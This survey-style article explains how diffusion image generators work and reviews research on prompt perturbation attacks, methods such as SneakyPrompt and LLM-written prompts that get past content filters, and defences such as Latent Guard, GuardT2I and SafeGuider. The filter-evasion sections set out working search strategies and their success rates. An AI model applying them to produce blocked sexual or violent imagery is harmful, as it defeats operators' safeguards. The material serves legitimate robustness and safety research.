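# Adversarial attacks and defences for diffusion-based image generators

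## How a diffusion image generator works and where its safeguards sit

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. It makes a new picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models that generate a picture to match a user's written request, called the prompt. Many such systems can also edit a picture that the user uploads. Their operators try to stop them from producing some kinds of image, mainly sexual, violent and hateful ones. An adversarial attack is an input chosen, by hand or with an optimisation program, to make the generator or its safeguards fail.

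Most of the research on these attacks used Stable Diffusion, mainly its 1.x versions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the model's wide use, citing an estimate that it had produced more than 12 billion images, or 80% of the AI-made images on the internet. Stable Diffusion also has open weights, which means anyone can download, run and alter the trained network's parameters.

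### From prompt to picture

A prompt such as "a watercolor painting of an otter", the example in Calvin University's course notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, goes first to the text encoder. This network splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Stable Diffusion 1.x takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images. OpenAI trained the pair to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, which are vectors placed so that similar meanings lie close together. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the model's developers, lists the text encoder as fixed and pretrained, so an attacker can study how changes in wording move the vectors without generating any pictures.

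The picture begins as noise. A seed number fixes that noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings normally give the same picture. Stable Diffusion works in a latent space, a compressed form of pictures, so the noise is much smaller than the final image. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each contains 786,432 numbers. Its latent has 64 by 64 positions with four values each, or 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because most of the information in a digital image is detail that people cannot perceive, and a model that works on pixels has to process all of it. They put the training time for the strongest pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

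The denoiser, the network that predicts the noise in the latent, then runs repeatedly. After each run, a sampling program removes part of the predicted noise. The Calvin notebook uses 30 such steps. At the end, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. An encoder does the reverse, compressing pictures into latents. Developers need it for training, and it also converts pictures that users upload.

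### What the denoiser learns

To train a denoiser, developers damage pictures on purpose and have the network estimate the damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard recipe. Applied to a clean latent z_0, their noising formula reads:

z_t = √(a_t) · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here e is random noise from a standard normal distribution, t is the number of the step, and a_t falls from nearly 1 (a clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure noise) as t grows. At a_t = 0.64, for instance, the latent is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. The noise term has variance 1 − a_t, in this case 0.36, and for a picture scaled to variance 1 the total stays at 1 throughout. (Zhang and colleagues print the variance as 1 − √(a_t) in their survey, which is a slip.)

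Ho and colleagues divided the process into 1,000 steps. For each training picture the program picks a step at random, mixes in the noise, and has the denoiser predict e. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is the average squared error of the prediction:

L = E ‖ e − e_θ(z_t, t, c) ‖²

In this expression, e_θ is the denoiser with weights θ, c stands for the prompt's vectors, and E is the average over pictures, captions, steps and noise. Rombach and colleagues added c to the loss, which Ho and colleagues had used without prompts. Anyone who holds the weights can compute this loss and its gradient for any picture and prompt. The gradient gives the direction to change an input to raise or lower the loss.

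Rearranging the noising formula gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step, found by subtracting √(1 − a_t) times the predicted noise from z_t and dividing the result by √(a_t). The estimate is rough while the latent is still mostly noise, but it lets a safeguard act on a picture's predicted content before the picture is complete.

To generate a picture, the sampler of Ho and colleagues goes through the steps from last to first, each time removing a little of the predicted noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. Running a large network a thousand times is slow, so later samplers skip steps, with some loss of quality (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*). This is why the otter example can use only 30 steps.

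### Cross-attention and guidance

The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.x is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. The prompt influences the picture through the U-Net's cross-attention layers, for which Rombach and colleagues give this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the picture, one for each position in the latent. The keys K and values V come from the text, one of each per token. The layer scores each query against each key by taking their dot product and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, which keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function then turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. A position where an animal is taking shape might put a weight of 0.7 on "otter" and spread the remaining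 0.3 over the other words. Learned matrices produce the keys and values from the text vectors, and altering those matrices changes what a word contributes to the picture without changing the text encoder. Several methods of concept erasure, which changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, work this way.

A second mechanism makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed to hide the caption from the network now and then during training, so that a single network learns to predict the noise both with a prompt and without one. In versions 1.3 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, CompVis dropped 10% of the captions for this purpose. During generation the denoiser makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

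ê = e_u + s · (e_c − e_u)

Here e_u is the prediction without the prompt, e_c the prediction with it, and s the guidance scale. If the denoiser predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 7.5, the value in CompVis' example code, gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. That is far outside the range between the two predictions, so guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes. Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w) · e_c − w · e_u, where w = s − 1. With w = 6.5, this also gives 3.75 − 1.30 = 2.45. Raising the scale makes pictures generated from the same prompt more alike.

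The exaggeration also applies to an attacker's changes. If new wording moves the prediction with the prompt from 0.5 to 0.6, the guided value rises from 2.45 to 3.2. A defence can prevent this for some kind of content by making the two predictions equal, because the scale then multiplies a difference of zero and the result stays at 0.2.

An older form of guidance, classifier guidance, pushed each step along the gradient of a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans observed that this can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier, so it was unclear whether the method improved the pictures or only their scores on classifier-based measures. The same doubt applies to any attack that uses one network both to search for a prompt and to judge the result.

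### Flow matching and transformers

Newer generators change both the path from picture to noise and the network. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, a paper from Stability AI, used rectified flow, a form of flow matching that connects picture and noise by a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · e, with t running from 0 to 1

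The network predicts a velocity, the rate at which the latent changes along this line, and its training target is e − z_0. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity backwards to t = 0. The prediction averages over many pictures that could have led to the same noisy latent, so the path bends and the sampler needs several steps, whereas a straight path would need only one. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes straightening the path by retraining the model on pairs of noise and the picture it generated from that noise.

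Esser and colleagues replaced the U-Net with a transformer. It cuts the latent into small patches, joins them with the text tokens in one sequence, and runs attention over all of it, with separate weights for text and image. Each layer updates the text vectors along with the image, whereas in Stable Diffusion 1.x the text vectors stay the same throughout generation. The model encodes the prompt with the language model T5 as well as CLIP. In a comparison on the same data, the joint design matched prompts better and produced higher-quality images than a transformer with cross-attention.

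Results on Stable Diffusion 1.x carry over unevenly to such models. The cross-attention matrices that some methods edit have no exact counterpart in these models, and a search that relies on CLIP's text encoder does not account for T5's contribution. Filters that check only the prompt or only the finished image do not depend on the denoiser's design.

### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene at five points between the collection of training pictures and the delivery of a result.

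| Point on the path | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data filtering | Developers remove unwanted pictures before training |
| Weights | Concept erasure | Developers alter the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content |
| Prompt | Prompt filter | A program checks the request before generation starts |
| Denoising | Steering | The sampler pushes the picture away from unwanted content at each step |
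| Finished image | Image filter | A classifier checks the picture before the user sees it |

Developers differ a good deal in how they screen training data. Esser and colleagues used detection models to remove explicit images from theirs. CompVis warned that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.x, contains adult material, and that the model was unfit for use in products without further safety mechanisms.

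How much protection each safeguard gives depends on who runs the model. A company that generates images on its own servers can apply all five, and its users cannot switch any of them off. With open weights, the user controls the program around the model and can leave out the prompt filter, the steering and the image filter. The effects of data filtering and concept erasure are part of the weights, but the user can fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of images, to restore what the developers removed.

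### What attackers want and what they can reach

In an untargeted attack, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the attacker slightly alters an ordinary prompt so that the picture no longer matches the request. This tests the generator's robustness and requires no safeguard to be present. In a targeted attack, by their definition, the attacker wants a forbidden picture, so the same prompt must both get past the safeguards and lead the denoiser to the forbidden content. These conditions conflict, since wording far enough from a subject to escape a filter may also fail to produce that subject. Usage varies between authors. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, reserve "adversarial attack" for inputs that cause incorrect results and use "jailbreak" when the result is unsafe.

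Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and look at the images that come back, which Wei and colleagues describe as the most difficult and most realistic setting. With white-box access, they have the model's weights, so they can compute gradients and use them to search for a prompt. Wei and colleagues add a gray-box level, at which the attacker can obtain the denoiser's intermediate outputs but not its weights. An ordinary customer has enough access to carry out a black-box attack. A defence that only white-box attacks can break may still be useful on a company's servers, but it offers little protection in a model whose weights are public.

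Poisoned training data are pictures or captions that an attacker plants in a training set to corrupt the model trained on it. A backdoor, as Truong and colleagues describe it, is a hidden response to a chosen trigger in the model's input. An attacker builds it in by poisoning the training data or manipulating the training procedure.

### How researchers measure success

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the content the defence should prevent. It depends on the judge, which may be a classifier or a group of people. Suppose that 40 of 100 pictures show forbidden content. A classifier that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will count 36 + 6 = 42 successes. Another that recognises 60% and flags no harmless ones will count 24 for the same attack and defence. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each picture has an independent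 20% chance of success and the attacker generates five per prompt, the expected rate is 20% per picture but about 67% per prompt, because a prompt needs only one success. Rates from two papers are comparable only if the judge and the counting rule are the same.

A good defence must lower the attack success rate and still let the model work well on harmless prompts, since a model that returned a grey square for every prompt would have a rate of zero. Researchers mostly use CLIP score, classifier accuracy and FID to check the defended model's output on harmless prompts.

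CLIP score is the similarity, usually cosine similarity, between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a prompt. An attack meant to produce the wrong picture should lower the score against the original prompt. Scoring against the altered prompt would be misleading, because the alteration may have changed CLIP's embedding of the text, and Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the same text encoder.

Classifier accuracy is the share of generated pictures in which an image classifier recognises the object named in the prompt. After concept erasure, it should be low for the erased object and unchanged for everything else. Accuracy for the erased object can also be low because the pictures are so damaged that the classifier recognises nothing in them, so accuracy for other objects is equally important.

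FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures image quality over a whole set of pictures. A trained network converts the generated pictures and a set of real ones into feature vectors, and the measure compares the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the two sets:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. A score is meaningful only for the reference pictures and feature network used to compute it. Ho and colleagues obtained 3.17 when they compared their model's output with the training images and 5.24 with the test images. Esser and colleagues computed FID on CLIP features instead of the usual Inception features, so their scores are on a different scale.

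A good FID also doesn't mean that pictures follow their prompts. Esser and colleagues compared several training variants on ImageNet, and one had a better CLIP score than the older diffusion formulation (0.254 against 0.245) but an FID more than twice as high (114 against 48, where lower is better). Reporting only one of the two scores can therefore hide damage that a defence has done to the model.

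## How small changes to a prompt change the picture

A text encoder produces vectors for any string of characters, even one that means nothing to people, and the denoiser uses them just as it would use the vectors for an ordinary caption. Misspellings can have a large effect because the encoder works on tokens. "Bicycle" may be a single token, while "bicylce" splits into shorter pieces that mostly occur in other words.

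In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP sorts news articles into four topics when one character in each article is changed. An attack program searched each article for the most damaging change. Under this attack, CLIP sorted 44.5% of the articles correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Attackers can use a generator's sensitivity to small prompt changes to get past a filter or bring back an erased concept, but this sensitivity is easier to study in untargeted attacks on prompts for harmless objects.

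### Three objectives

In 2023 three groups automated the search for damaging edits. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu looked for edits that move the prompt's embedding (*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*). ATM (Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models), a method from Du, Li and colleagues, searches for edits that make an image classifier fail to recognise the requested object (*Stable Diffusion is Unstable*). Gao, Zhang and colleagues compared sets of pictures from before and after the edit (*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*).

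| Attack | Access | Edit | Quantity the search optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Text encoder's weights | Five characters added to the prompt | Similarity between the old and new prompt embeddings (lowered) |
| ATM, by Du and colleagues | All weights | Other words replaced or added, with the object's name kept | Classifier's margin in favour of the right object (lowered) |
| Gao and colleagues | Prompts and pictures only | Typos, look-alike letters, sound-alike spellings | Distance between two sets of pictures (raised) |

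### Moving the embedding

If x is the original prompt, x′ the prompt with five extra characters and τ the text encoder, the search by Zhuang and colleagues minimises

cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search takes little compute because it never runs the denoiser. An earlier attack that the paper cites needed 10,000 queries to the generator for each adversarial prompt.

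The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 prompts and ten pictures per prompt, and scored every picture against the original prompt. The best search method, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates promising strings, lowered the average CLIP score from 0.277 to 0.203. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271, so nearly all of the drop came from the search, although 20 prompts are a small sample.

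Adding one of the strings to a prompt for a black bicycle against a brick wall produced robots. The string contained the letter E, so the experimenters suspected a link with the film *WALL-E*. Adding only "E" or "WALLE" left the bicycle in place, with CLIP scores of 0.297 and 0.291, against 0.293 for the unaltered prompt. The full string lowered the score to 0.217, so an association that people can recognise explains little of the effect.

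A second version of the attack removes one object and leaves the rest of the scene. Zhuang and colleagues took pairs of sentences with and without the object and found the embedding entries that changed in the same direction in nearly every pair. They then restricted the search to those entries. The pictures' similarity to that object fell from 0.229 to 0.186. Random characters lowered it to 0.223.

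### Fooling a classifier

ATM works on the finished picture. Its loss is

max(0, h_y − h_other + κ)

where h_y is the classifier's score for the requested object, h_other is its highest score for anything else, and κ is a chosen margin. Lowering the loss to zero means that some other object leads by at least κ. A program cannot follow a gradient from one word to the next, so during the search ATM represents each changeable word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The gradient adjusts the weights, and the program then draws actual words from them. Two further terms favour fluent text and similarity to the original prompt.

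Du and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with prompts for the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their method, ATM, succeeded for 91.1% of the classes with short prompts of the form "A photo of" plus the object's name, and for 81.2% with longer descriptions. Random edits succeeded for 79.2% and 41.4%. ATM's search therefore added only about 12 percentage points on short prompts. It added about 40 on long prompts, but the random edits there also changed the text less (similarity to the original was 0.94, against 0.84 for ATM, on a scale where 1 means identical).

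These rates are hard to interpret because the same CLIP classifier was used to guide the search and to measure its success. Some successes may therefore be pictures that a person would accept as matching the prompt. The results also lack a failure rate for the unaltered prompts, which is unlikely to be zero when the classifier has to distinguish 1,000 classes.

### Four patterns of failure

The successful prompts shared four patterns, two of which seem to arise during denoising. When ATM replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a description of a mountain, a peafowl replaced the mountain in the picture. Du and colleagues attributed this to generation speed, arguing that an object that takes shape in fewer steps fixes the outline before the other one appears. They measured how soon unfinished pictures came to resemble the final ones, and found large differences between classes. They also encoded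 the mountain and the peafowl separately and joined the vectors afterwards, so the text encoder could not have mixed the two. The mountain still disappeared, which places the failure after the text encoder, but the experiment did not test whether changing an object's speed would change the outcome.

Coarse similarity is a better-supported explanation. A prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather with the outline of a salmon. To test the explanation, Du and colleagues started a picture with the salmon prompt, switched to the feather prompt after a few steps, and again got a feather shaped like a fish. Switching to "magician" produced no such blend, because the outlines of a salmon and a magician have little in common.

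The remaining patterns concern the text. "A photo of a bat" produced the animal, but adding "and a ball" produced a baseball bat. A map of the word's influence on the picture showed that the baseball bat came from the word "bat". Most people would read the longer prompt the same way, so ATM's success rate includes some pictures that reasonably match the altered prompt.

Word position also mattered. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear", which came before "clogs", with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch", which came after it, left the clogs in place. "Footwear" and "Dutch" also differ in how much they say about the object, so the experimenters tried "cat", "pistol" and "clogs" in different orders in one short prompt. They concluded that order can affect the picture even when the meaning stays the same.

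### Typos and sets of pictures

Gao and colleagues limited themselves to mistakes that people might make. In a prompt for a red ball, "red" might become "rde" (a typo), "rêd" (a look-alike) or "read" (a sound-alike). A single picture is a poor guide to the effect of such an edit, since a new seed changes the picture anyway. The search therefore compares several pictures y from the original prompt with several pictures y′ from the altered one. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

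MMD² = mean k(y, y) + mean k(y′, y′) − 2 · mean k(y, y′)

Here k is the cosine similarity between the features that a pretrained image network computes for two pictures. Suppose pictures within each set have an average similarity of 0.8. If the average similarity between the sets is also 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, and the edit has changed nothing beyond the usual variation. If the average similarity between the sets is 0.5, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6.

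The search doesn't need access to the model's weights. It removes each word in turn to see which ones affect the pictures most, then tries misspellings of those words and keeps the most damaging. When the search used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as its objective, typos and look-alikes required fewer than two character edits per prompt on average, and sound-alikes required about four.

Three people rated how well the pictures matched the original prompt before and after the attack, and a drop of more than one point counted as a success. The MMD attack on Stable Diffusion succeeded for 70% to 84% of prompts, depending on the kind of edit and the source of the prompts. These rates are slightly too high because the calculation left out prompts whose rating rose by more than one point. Human ratings are still better evidence than ATM's classifier. Both papers also showed failures on commercial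 generators of the time, but only as sample pictures.

Zhuang and colleagues traced the weakness to the text encoder. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing a search that only moved the embedding with one that changed the pictures while keeping the embedding close to the original. For typos in one set of prompts, each point of similarity lost between the texts went with a 0.21-point drop in similarity between picture and prompt in the embedding search, and a 0.46-point drop in the other search, so the text encoder is only part of the problem. Part of the difference between the two figures may come from the measurement, because the text similarity compares one summary vector per prompt, while the denoiser receives a vector for every token.

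### Training a steadier encoder

In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues found little work on defending generators against prompts with small errors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed such a defence a year later. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder to minimise

max ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²

averaged over many captions S. The maximum is over versions S′ with one changed character, f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one. The new encoder thus learns to give a misspelled caption the embedding that the old encoder gave the correct one. It can replace the old encoder without any retraining of the denoiser.

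Accuracy on the attacked news articles rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL (a later version with two CLIP text encoders), pictures from attacked prompts matched the original captions better.

The training had to exclude edits that create a new English word. Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and a generator should then produce a car. Without this rule, training pushes the two words towards the same embedding. In one comparison, training without the rule reduced CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%.

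### Larger encoders and video models

Keeping the embedding stable helps only if changes in the embedding are what spoil the output. Li, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *T2VAttack* on four video generators from 2023 and 2024. ModelScope uses CLIP as its text encoder, CogVideoX and Open-Sora use the larger language model T5, and HunyuanVideo uses Llama, another large language model. A separate network scored each video out of 100 for how well it matched the original prompt, and the unattacked videos scored between 80 and 83.

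Li and colleagues first adapted the five-character attack to each model's own encoder. It lowered the score by 3.3 points on ModelScope, 2.8 on CogVideoX, 2.4 on Open-Sora and 0.8 on HunyuanVideo. The attack also had little effect on the CLIP-based model, so a larger encoder cannot be the whole reason it failed.

One attack on video generators adds a single ordinary word to the front of the prompt, chosen by trying several dozen and scoring the resulting videos. It lowered the scores by 21 to 30 points. On ModelScope, adding the word lowered the score more than deleting the most important word of the prompt (25.1 points against 21.8). Replacing words with near-synonyms worked about as well. In one CogVideoX example, changing "drinking" to "drink" removed the panda from a video of a panda drinking coffee.

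The two attacks moved ModelScope's prompt embeddings by similar amounts, yet one damaged the videos about ten times as much as the other. Within the five-character attack, how far the embeddings moved was almost uncorrelated with the loss in score (correlation at most 0.08). Some of the gap between the attacks reflects the method, because the study used the same network to select the inserted words and score the videos, and had no human judges. Even so, a defence that only keeps embeddings close to their original positions seems unlikely to stop attacks like this one.

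Single words could also suppress motion. On Open-Sora, measured movement fell from 67.9 to 5.5 out of 100. Li and colleagues caution that some low readings on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo came from smaller moving objects or calmer backgrounds, even though the motion was still present. HunyuanVideo was the least affected overall, but its text encoder may not be the reason, because it is also a very large model and rewrites prompts before generating.

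There is less evidence on newer image generators. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applied ordinary rewordings and errors to prompts for several of them. The average CLIP score of one commercial model, FLUX-1.1-Pro, fell only from 32.05 to 32.00. Random characters had little effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 either, so this result does not show what an adversarial search might find. *Imag-Eval* (2026) found that recent generators still have trouble with typos when the prompt specifies words to be written in the picture. In 30% of the failures it examined, the model wrote a different misspelling from the one requested. A generator could fail this test of lettering and still produce the right object.

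Researchers still develop searches against Stable Diffusion, such as *CAHS-Attack* (2025), a black-box method guided by CLIP. But none of the measured results above comes from an optimised attack on an image generator that combines CLIP with T5, as the model of Esser and colleagues does. The video results make it likely that well-chosen words would still mislead such a generator, but it is not known whether five meaningless characters would.

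## Filters that check the prompt

A prompt filter can pass a request on to the generator, refuse it or change its wording. Checking text takes far less computing than generating a picture and checking that. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own filter took 0.06 seconds per prompt, on hardware that needed 17.8 seconds to generate one Stable Diffusion picture. But an attacker can look for wording that a filter accepts and the generator still turns into forbidden content.

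### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The simplest filter refuses any prompt that contains a word on a forbidden list. Checking the list takes very little computation, and an operator can add a word at any time. But the filter misses synonyms, and if it also matches parts of words, it can refuse harmless prompts. For example, a list containing "gun" would block "the race has begun". In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested a list of 145 concepts on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The list classified 89.5% of the prompts correctly when the harmful ones used the listed terms, but only 48.2% after a language model had replaced those terms with synonyms.

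A text classifier is a network that developers train on texts labelled harmful or harmless. It reads the whole prompt and estimates the probability that it is harmful, and the system refuses the prompt if that probability is above a chosen threshold. A classifier can recognise a forbidden subject even when the prompt contains no blocklisted words, provided its training examples included something similar. To cover a new subject, developers usually have to collect new examples and retrain it.

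An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried this with a seven-billion-parameter model. It classified about 75% of the prompts correctly, whether they used listed terms or synonyms, and took 0.38 seconds per prompt.

A language model can rewrite a request instead of refusing it, then send the new version to the generator. A string designed for the generator's text encoder then works only if it survives the rewriting. A fluent request survives more easily because it may contain nothing that the language model would change.

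### Why the filter and the generator disagree

All these filters process the prompt with a different program from the generator's text encoder. For example, one often-tested classifier was trained on Reddit posts, while the CLIP text encoder was trained on captions. CLIP may give a made-up word an embedding close to that of a forbidden word, but nothing in the classifier's training connects the made-up word with harm, so the classifier gives the prompt a low score.

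Let p be a prompt that the filter F refuses, so F(p) = 1, and let τ be the generator's text encoder. The attacker wants another prompt p′ such that

F(p′) = 0 and cos(τ(p′), τ(p)) is high

Here the attacker keeps this similarity high so that the generator still produces the picture the filter is meant to block. The five-character attack of Zhuang and colleagues instead lowered the same similarity to spoil a picture.

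*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such prompts. Its program treats the generator and its filter as a black box. It replaces the words most likely to have caused a refusal, sends the new prompt, and learns from the result by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices to increase its reward. If the system accepts the prompt, the reward is the similarity between the returned picture and the original forbidden prompt. If the system refuses, the program receives a penalty. The program therefore learns to choose replacements that pass the filter and keep the forbidden meaning.

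The experimenters used 200 forbidden prompts that ChatGPT had written. Against a word list on Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt succeeded every time and needed 2.3 requests per prompt on average. Against the classifier trained on Reddit posts it succeeded for 78.8% of prompts, with 19.7 requests. Over six filters, some of which checked text and others pictures, the averages were 96.4% and 14.7 requests. On DALL-E 2, as OpenAI offered it in 2023, the rate was 57.2%, with 24.5 requests. (The paper defines the rate as successes divided by requests, but a rate of 100% at 2.3 requests each is possible only if it counts prompts.)

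The 78.8% figure understates how well the classifier worked as a defence, because the classifier also forced the search further from the original subject. The FID between the attack's pictures and those from the original prompts was 156 with the classifier and 104 with the word list (lower means more alike).

SneakyPrompt, which learns from refusals, took 9.5 requests per prompt against Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, compared with 1,094 for blind trial and error. An operator who counts refusals per account could easily stop the blind search, but would have to react within a few dozen requests to stop SneakyPrompt. Attackers can also reuse successful prompts. A text filter always gives the same result for the same text, so every prompt that had passed one passed it again. Filters that check the picture stopped roughly three in ten of the reused prompts, because a new seed produces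 a different picture.

### Checking the generator's own embedding

Two defences from 2024 reduce the mismatch by working on the vectors that the generator's text encoder produces. Such a filter should therefore be able to detect a made-up word that the denoiser would treat as having a forbidden meaning.

Latent Guard is a word list that compares meanings instead of characters. Liu and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts about 578 concepts, then rewrite each prompt without the harmful part. "A man gets murdered", for instance, became "a man gets kissed". They trained a small network on 32,528 such pairs. The network takes the CLIP vectors of a prompt and a listed concept and uses cross-attention to give more weight to the words in the prompt that relate to the concept. Training moves a prompt's embedding towards the concept it contains and moves harmless prompts away. The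 decision rule is

refuse if D(h_c, h_p,c) < γ for any concept c on the list

where D is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), h_c is the embedding of the concept, h_p,c is the embedding of the prompt as weighted for that concept, and γ is the threshold. An operator can add a concept without retraining, and checking 578 concepts takes about a millisecond.

Latent Guard classified 86.8% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones named the concept, 82.8% when they used synonyms, and 82.9% when an attack program had replaced the concept with an optimised string. Half of the prompts were harmless, so the share of harmful prompts missed and the share of harmless prompts refused add up to twice the error rate, or 26.4% for the first result. An accuracy of 86.8% could therefore mean that the filter caught about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly refused about 13% of harmless ones,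 or that it caught about 97% and wrongly refused about 23%.

The harmless prompts and the threshold stayed the same throughout, so the accuracies show how much detection each filter lost to the attack. Optimised strings lowered Latent Guard's detection rate by about 8 percentage points and the word list's by about 44. On two collections of prompts from other sources, Latent Guard's accuracy was 79.4% and 70.1%, even with its threshold adjusted to each collection. With only half of the concepts on its list, its accuracy on the first collection fell to 60.0%.

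GuardT2I turns the prompt's embedding back into words. Yang, Gao and colleagues trained a language model on ten million captions from LAION-COCO, a collection of captions for web images, to reconstruct each caption from its embedding. They left harmful captions in the data so that the model would learn the vocabulary, but they needed no attack prompts or labels. The filter blocks a prompt if the reconstruction contains one of 25 forbidden words, or if a second network rates the reconstruction as too different in meaning from the prompt. The reconstruction of "A rose pattern with many different flowers" added "and roses" and had a similarity of 0.98 to the original. The attack prompts shown in the paper scored between 0.01 and 0.37. Nearly all of the filter's performance comes from comparing meanings, since the word list alone performed only slightly better than chance on three of the four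 collections it was tested on.

GuardT2I wrongly refused an average of 19.3% of harmless prompts over six collections when its threshold was set to catch 95% of attack prompts. The rate ranged from 0.35% to 41.7% across collections. In another test, with 5% false alarms allowed, 11.7% of attacks with sexual prompts succeeded.

They also tested an attacker who has the weights of both the filter and the generator. They added a term for GuardT2I to the objective of MMA-Diffusion, a gradient-based attack, and varied its importance. As the term became more important, the share of prompts that passed the filter rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those that still produced forbidden pictures fell from 36% to 13%. The product of the two shares never exceeded 16% in these tests, but doubling the length of the search raised the best result to 24%.

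### From odd strings to fluent text

SneakyPrompt's replacements are gibberish, which makes them easy to spot. A common test is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) )

T is the number of tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20; if the probability is 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. Lower perplexity means more natural text, although Zhang and colleagues state the reverse in their survey. They also point out that a grammar checker could catch nearly all the targeted attacks they reviewed, except those that use a language model to write the prompt.

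Researchers therefore used language models to write the prompts in later tests. These prompts are ordinary sentences with ordinary perplexity, so a threshold low enough to block them would also block many legitimate users. In *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) reported that such prompts passed most of the tested filters nearly every time, after only a few requests each.

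The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that other filters also detect harmful prompts more easily when the wording is odd. Their seven-billion-parameter language model's detection rate was about 24 percentage points higher for harmful prompts containing optimised strings than for those naming the harmful concept outright. This is most likely because the gibberish itself looked suspicious, a clue that fluent wording removes.

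*ART* (2024) uses a language model to write prompts that contain nothing harmful. A second model examines each picture and suggests changes to the prompt, and three text detectors then check that the prompts are safe. The method produced an unsafe picture from a safe prompt in 56% to 63% of cases on three open models. Software judged both the prompts and the pictures, so some of these successes may be errors by the image detectors. Still, the result suggests a limit on any check of the text, because the harmful content comes from associations that the generator learned in training and the prompt may give no sign of it.

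### A later defence and an outside test

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the vector of the end marker, a token that CLIP places after the last word and whose vector summarises the prompt. They found that these vectors form separate groups for attack prompts and ordinary captions. They measured the distance between groups by maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues used for pictures. Odd strings were 0.99 from ordinary captions, and prompts with indirect wording were only 0.50 away. SafeGuider is a three-layer network trained to separate the groups. The data consisted of about 9,300 harmless captions and 10,600 attack prompts, with a fifth of the total held back for testing.

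SafeGuider edits the prompts it flags instead of refusing them. It searches for words to leave out until the remaining text scores as safe and is still close in meaning to the original, and the generator draws from that text. In tests with sexual prompts, a detector found 82% to 93% less nudity in pictures made with SafeGuider than in the undefended model's pictures. Refusing every flagged prompt would probably have removed more, since SafeGuider missed at most 5.5% of the sexual prompts.

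The same study tested older filters, and the table shows the results for sexual content.

| Share of prompts | Open text classifier | GuardT2I | SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt's strings missed | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Indirectly worded prompts by people missed | 25.0% | 25.5% | 5.5% |
| Prompts from the *ART* collection missed | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.1% |
| Harmless captions refused or flagged, Conceptual Captions | 29.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
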